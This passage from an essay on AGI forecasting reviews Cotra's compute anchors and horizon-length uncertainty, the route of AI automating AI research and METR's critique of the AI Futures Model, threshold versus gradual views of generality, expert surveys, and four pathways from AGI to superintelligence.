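For the evolution estimate, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most with nervous systems as simple as a small worm's, at 10⁴ FLOP a second each. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP, or about 10¹⁸ times the computation that went into GPT-3. This hypothesis, which estimates the computation implied by the argument from evolution, gives the highest figure because it counts every animal's brain and assumes that engineers can search for a good learner no more efficiently than natural selection did. Cotra gave it much less weight than the three hypotheses based on horizon length, and thought researchers could improve on evolution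 by using smaller populations and clearer measures of success.

### How far short training carries

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She argued it could be long because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent is much less efficient, so training would have to produce a model with a better learning process of its own. Natural selection may have needed whole lifetimes to separate slightly better learners from slightly worse ones, and developers might too.

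On the other hand, a model might learn long tasks from short ones. It could imitate experts, or combine many short steps of reasoning. Practising sums of many lengths would probably teach it a rule that also works for longer sums.

Cotra shows how much depends on this with a calculation. Suppose a fraction *q* of the training data can go to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. If *q* is 0.8, because short skills transfer well, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If *q* is 0.2, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

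Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that events have ruled out the short horizon, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and can almost do tasks that take a day. But this confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do with the length of its training examples. If a model that learned mainly by predicting one token at a time can do a day's work, that supports the short horizon. It is unclear how strongly, because models no longer learn only by predicting the next token. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stages after pretraining have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more, and those stages can include much longer tasks.

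Cotra's forecast put AGI around the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to her underestimate of how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with how efficiently developers use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year, mostly because algorithms improved faster than she had assumed.

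Faster growth also makes the horizon matter less for the date. The long horizon requires a training run ten million times larger than the short one. Developers would need 12.6 years to reach that increase at 3.6-fold annual growth, but 6.8 years at 10.7-fold. If the faster growth continues, people can therefore disagree enormously about how well skills transfer and still give dates within a decade of each other.

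### Letting AI build the general system

Developers may not need to train a general system directly. They could train an AI mainly on programming and AI research, then have it design the general system. Only the data and environments in the later training stages would be narrow, since the AI would still start with broad pretraining. The system it designed could also train on broad data, so this route could work even if narrow training never produces general ability by transfer.

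The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, models this route in detail. The first milestone in its model is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

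The AI Futures Model relies on time horizons, which measure the programming tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. The research organisation METR, which produces these measurements, is one of the model's critics. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing just one of them could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the one before.

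An example with invented figures shows why this matters. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes 10% longer instead, the tenth doubling alone takes more than nine months. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview about the group's earlier scenario, includes the question of when time horizons become infinite.

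METR's eight-parameter model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. However, METR acknowledges that the model doesn't separate software engineering from research taste, the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Research taste is the part of the indirect route most likely to depend on broad ability. A program can check whether code runs, but the value of a research direction may take months to become clear. Cotra expected that an automated scientist would need to learn unfamiliar ideas quickly, which is close to the general capability that the route is supposed to produce.

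If research taste can come from practice on AI experiments alone, the route avoids this problem. If it requires wide knowledge or quick learning in new fields, developers would have to solve much of the original problem first. Automating programming alone might not be enough. If programming takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of only

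1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

Even instant programming would only double the speed.

Genewein and colleagues point to other limits. AI systems doing research would still have to wait for experiments and for factories to make better chips, and progress could stall if nobody can evaluate the results quickly and reliably enough. But they note that AI already speeds up research, and that large numbers of these systems could matter even if none were better than a human researcher.

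### A sudden threshold or a gradual spread

Yudkowsky expects general intelligence to have a core that a system either has or lacks. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis defended a similar view in 2023. In this view, a system without the core relies on rules of thumb that it has to correct by trial and error. Once it has the core, it can invent concepts and use them to build others without waiting for outside feedback, so its abilities could quickly spread to new subjects.

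Ruthenis's main evidence is that people seem able to understand any animal's behaviour and any natural process they study. Without a general core, he would expect them to meet things they could not grasp at all. This evidence is suggestive, but as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, people might fail to notice what they cannot understand.

Critics reply that many abilities that once seemed to need such a core, including planning, strategic games and language, turned out not to. They add that even a real threshold need not cause a sudden jump, because the skills behind it could grow steadily and AI research already has many feedback loops. A simple sum shows how steady growth could still lead to an abrupt change. If each new idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, one idea eventually produces a total of

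1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* is 1, the total has no limit. It is an open question whether anything in AI behaves like *r*.

Ngo expects generality to spread gradually. In 2023 he proposed describing AI systems by how much time human experts get for each task when the two are compared. On most cognitive tasks, a one-minute AGI would beat most experts given one minute per task, and a one-month AGI would beat most experts given a month.

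On the threshold view, a narrowly trained system could have only narrow skills for a long time and then suddenly become competent at unrelated tasks, if its domain is demanding enough to require the core. Ngo's view suggests that the system would improve first at tasks similar to those it was trained on, and would remain poor at very different ones without more relevant training.

The evidence so far fits Ngo's view better. RL on mathematics improved performance on some other tasks and harmed it on others. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without showing wider ability, although its network had no way to show any. General models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose suddenly, but changing two settings nearly tripled one model's score, so a sudden rise in a benchmark score may not reflect a similar rise in ability.

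These results don't refute the threshold view, because its supporters can say that no system has crossed the threshold yet. Ruthenis thought that people could not clearly tell a weak general intelligence from a very capable system just below the threshold by its behaviour. A small discovery might only combine known ideas, and most people could not make a discovery that clearly required new concepts.

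AI has since made discoveries that are beyond most people. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in October 2026 that AI had also refuted, with a machine-checked proof, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some problems are for computers. If systems that did this still lack the core, it is hard to say what evidence would show that they had it. Yet such systems still struggle with continual learning and robust planning. This unevenness is easier to explain if systems acquire generality in pieces.

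### What experts expect

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field. The survey is evidence of doubt about the scale position, but it provides little evidence of which alternative experts prefer, because someone who wanted more varied training and someone who wanted a new architecture could both have answered "unlikely". It also predates most of the recent progress.

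Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) still see a "relatively broad consensus" that pretraining, fine-tuning and extra computation when the model is used are not enough for AGI. They list continual learning, better memory and reliable decisions in interactive environments among the missing capabilities. They expect further development of present methods to provide some of these without a completely new architecture.

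This helps explain why someone can have doubts about scaling and still expect AGI soon. Hassabis, who proposed the 1911 test, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026, Kanchwala reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis had said in earlier interviews that it may need one or two more breakthroughs, so his forecast seems to assume that researchers will soon make any that are needed.

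Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Genewein's co-authors, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, a lower bar than matching the best experts. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he had reached an early version of this forecast by extrapolating the growth of computation and data, which he expected to encourage the discovery of better algorithms. That is mainly an argument from scale, and it doesn't require a particular architecture or a view on how varied the data must be.

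### Four pathways beyond AGI

*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. All four start from a system that is already general, so they don't show how to build one, but two depend directly on the same dispute. The uncertainties in the table come from a longer report by Genewein and colleagues.

| Pathway | Main uncertainty | Dependence on breadth or architecture |
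|---|---|---|
| Scaling models and data | Whether more scale keeps producing broad new abilities | Breadth, if human text runs out and new data must replace it |
| New technological paradigms | What they will be and when they will arrive | Architecture, or new ways of training |
| Better coordination between agents | How abilities emerge in large groups | Little, since a group can combine specialists |
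| Recursive self-improvement | Whether improvement accelerates or fades | Indirect, through the skills that AI research needs |

Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer broad data when scaling. AIXI's bias depends on the programming language its designer chooses, and they suggest that a practical remedy may be to train a general predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. Much of the bias would then come from the data instead of the designer. They also warn that adding computation to a crude search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, so scaling still needs good inductive biases.

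Coordination is closest to Drexler's picture of many specialised services that together have general ability. Human groups gain from both parallel work and specialisation, but today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from parallel work. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether many copies of one model, given different instructions, would vary enough to gain from specialisation too. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents will dramatically increase capability.
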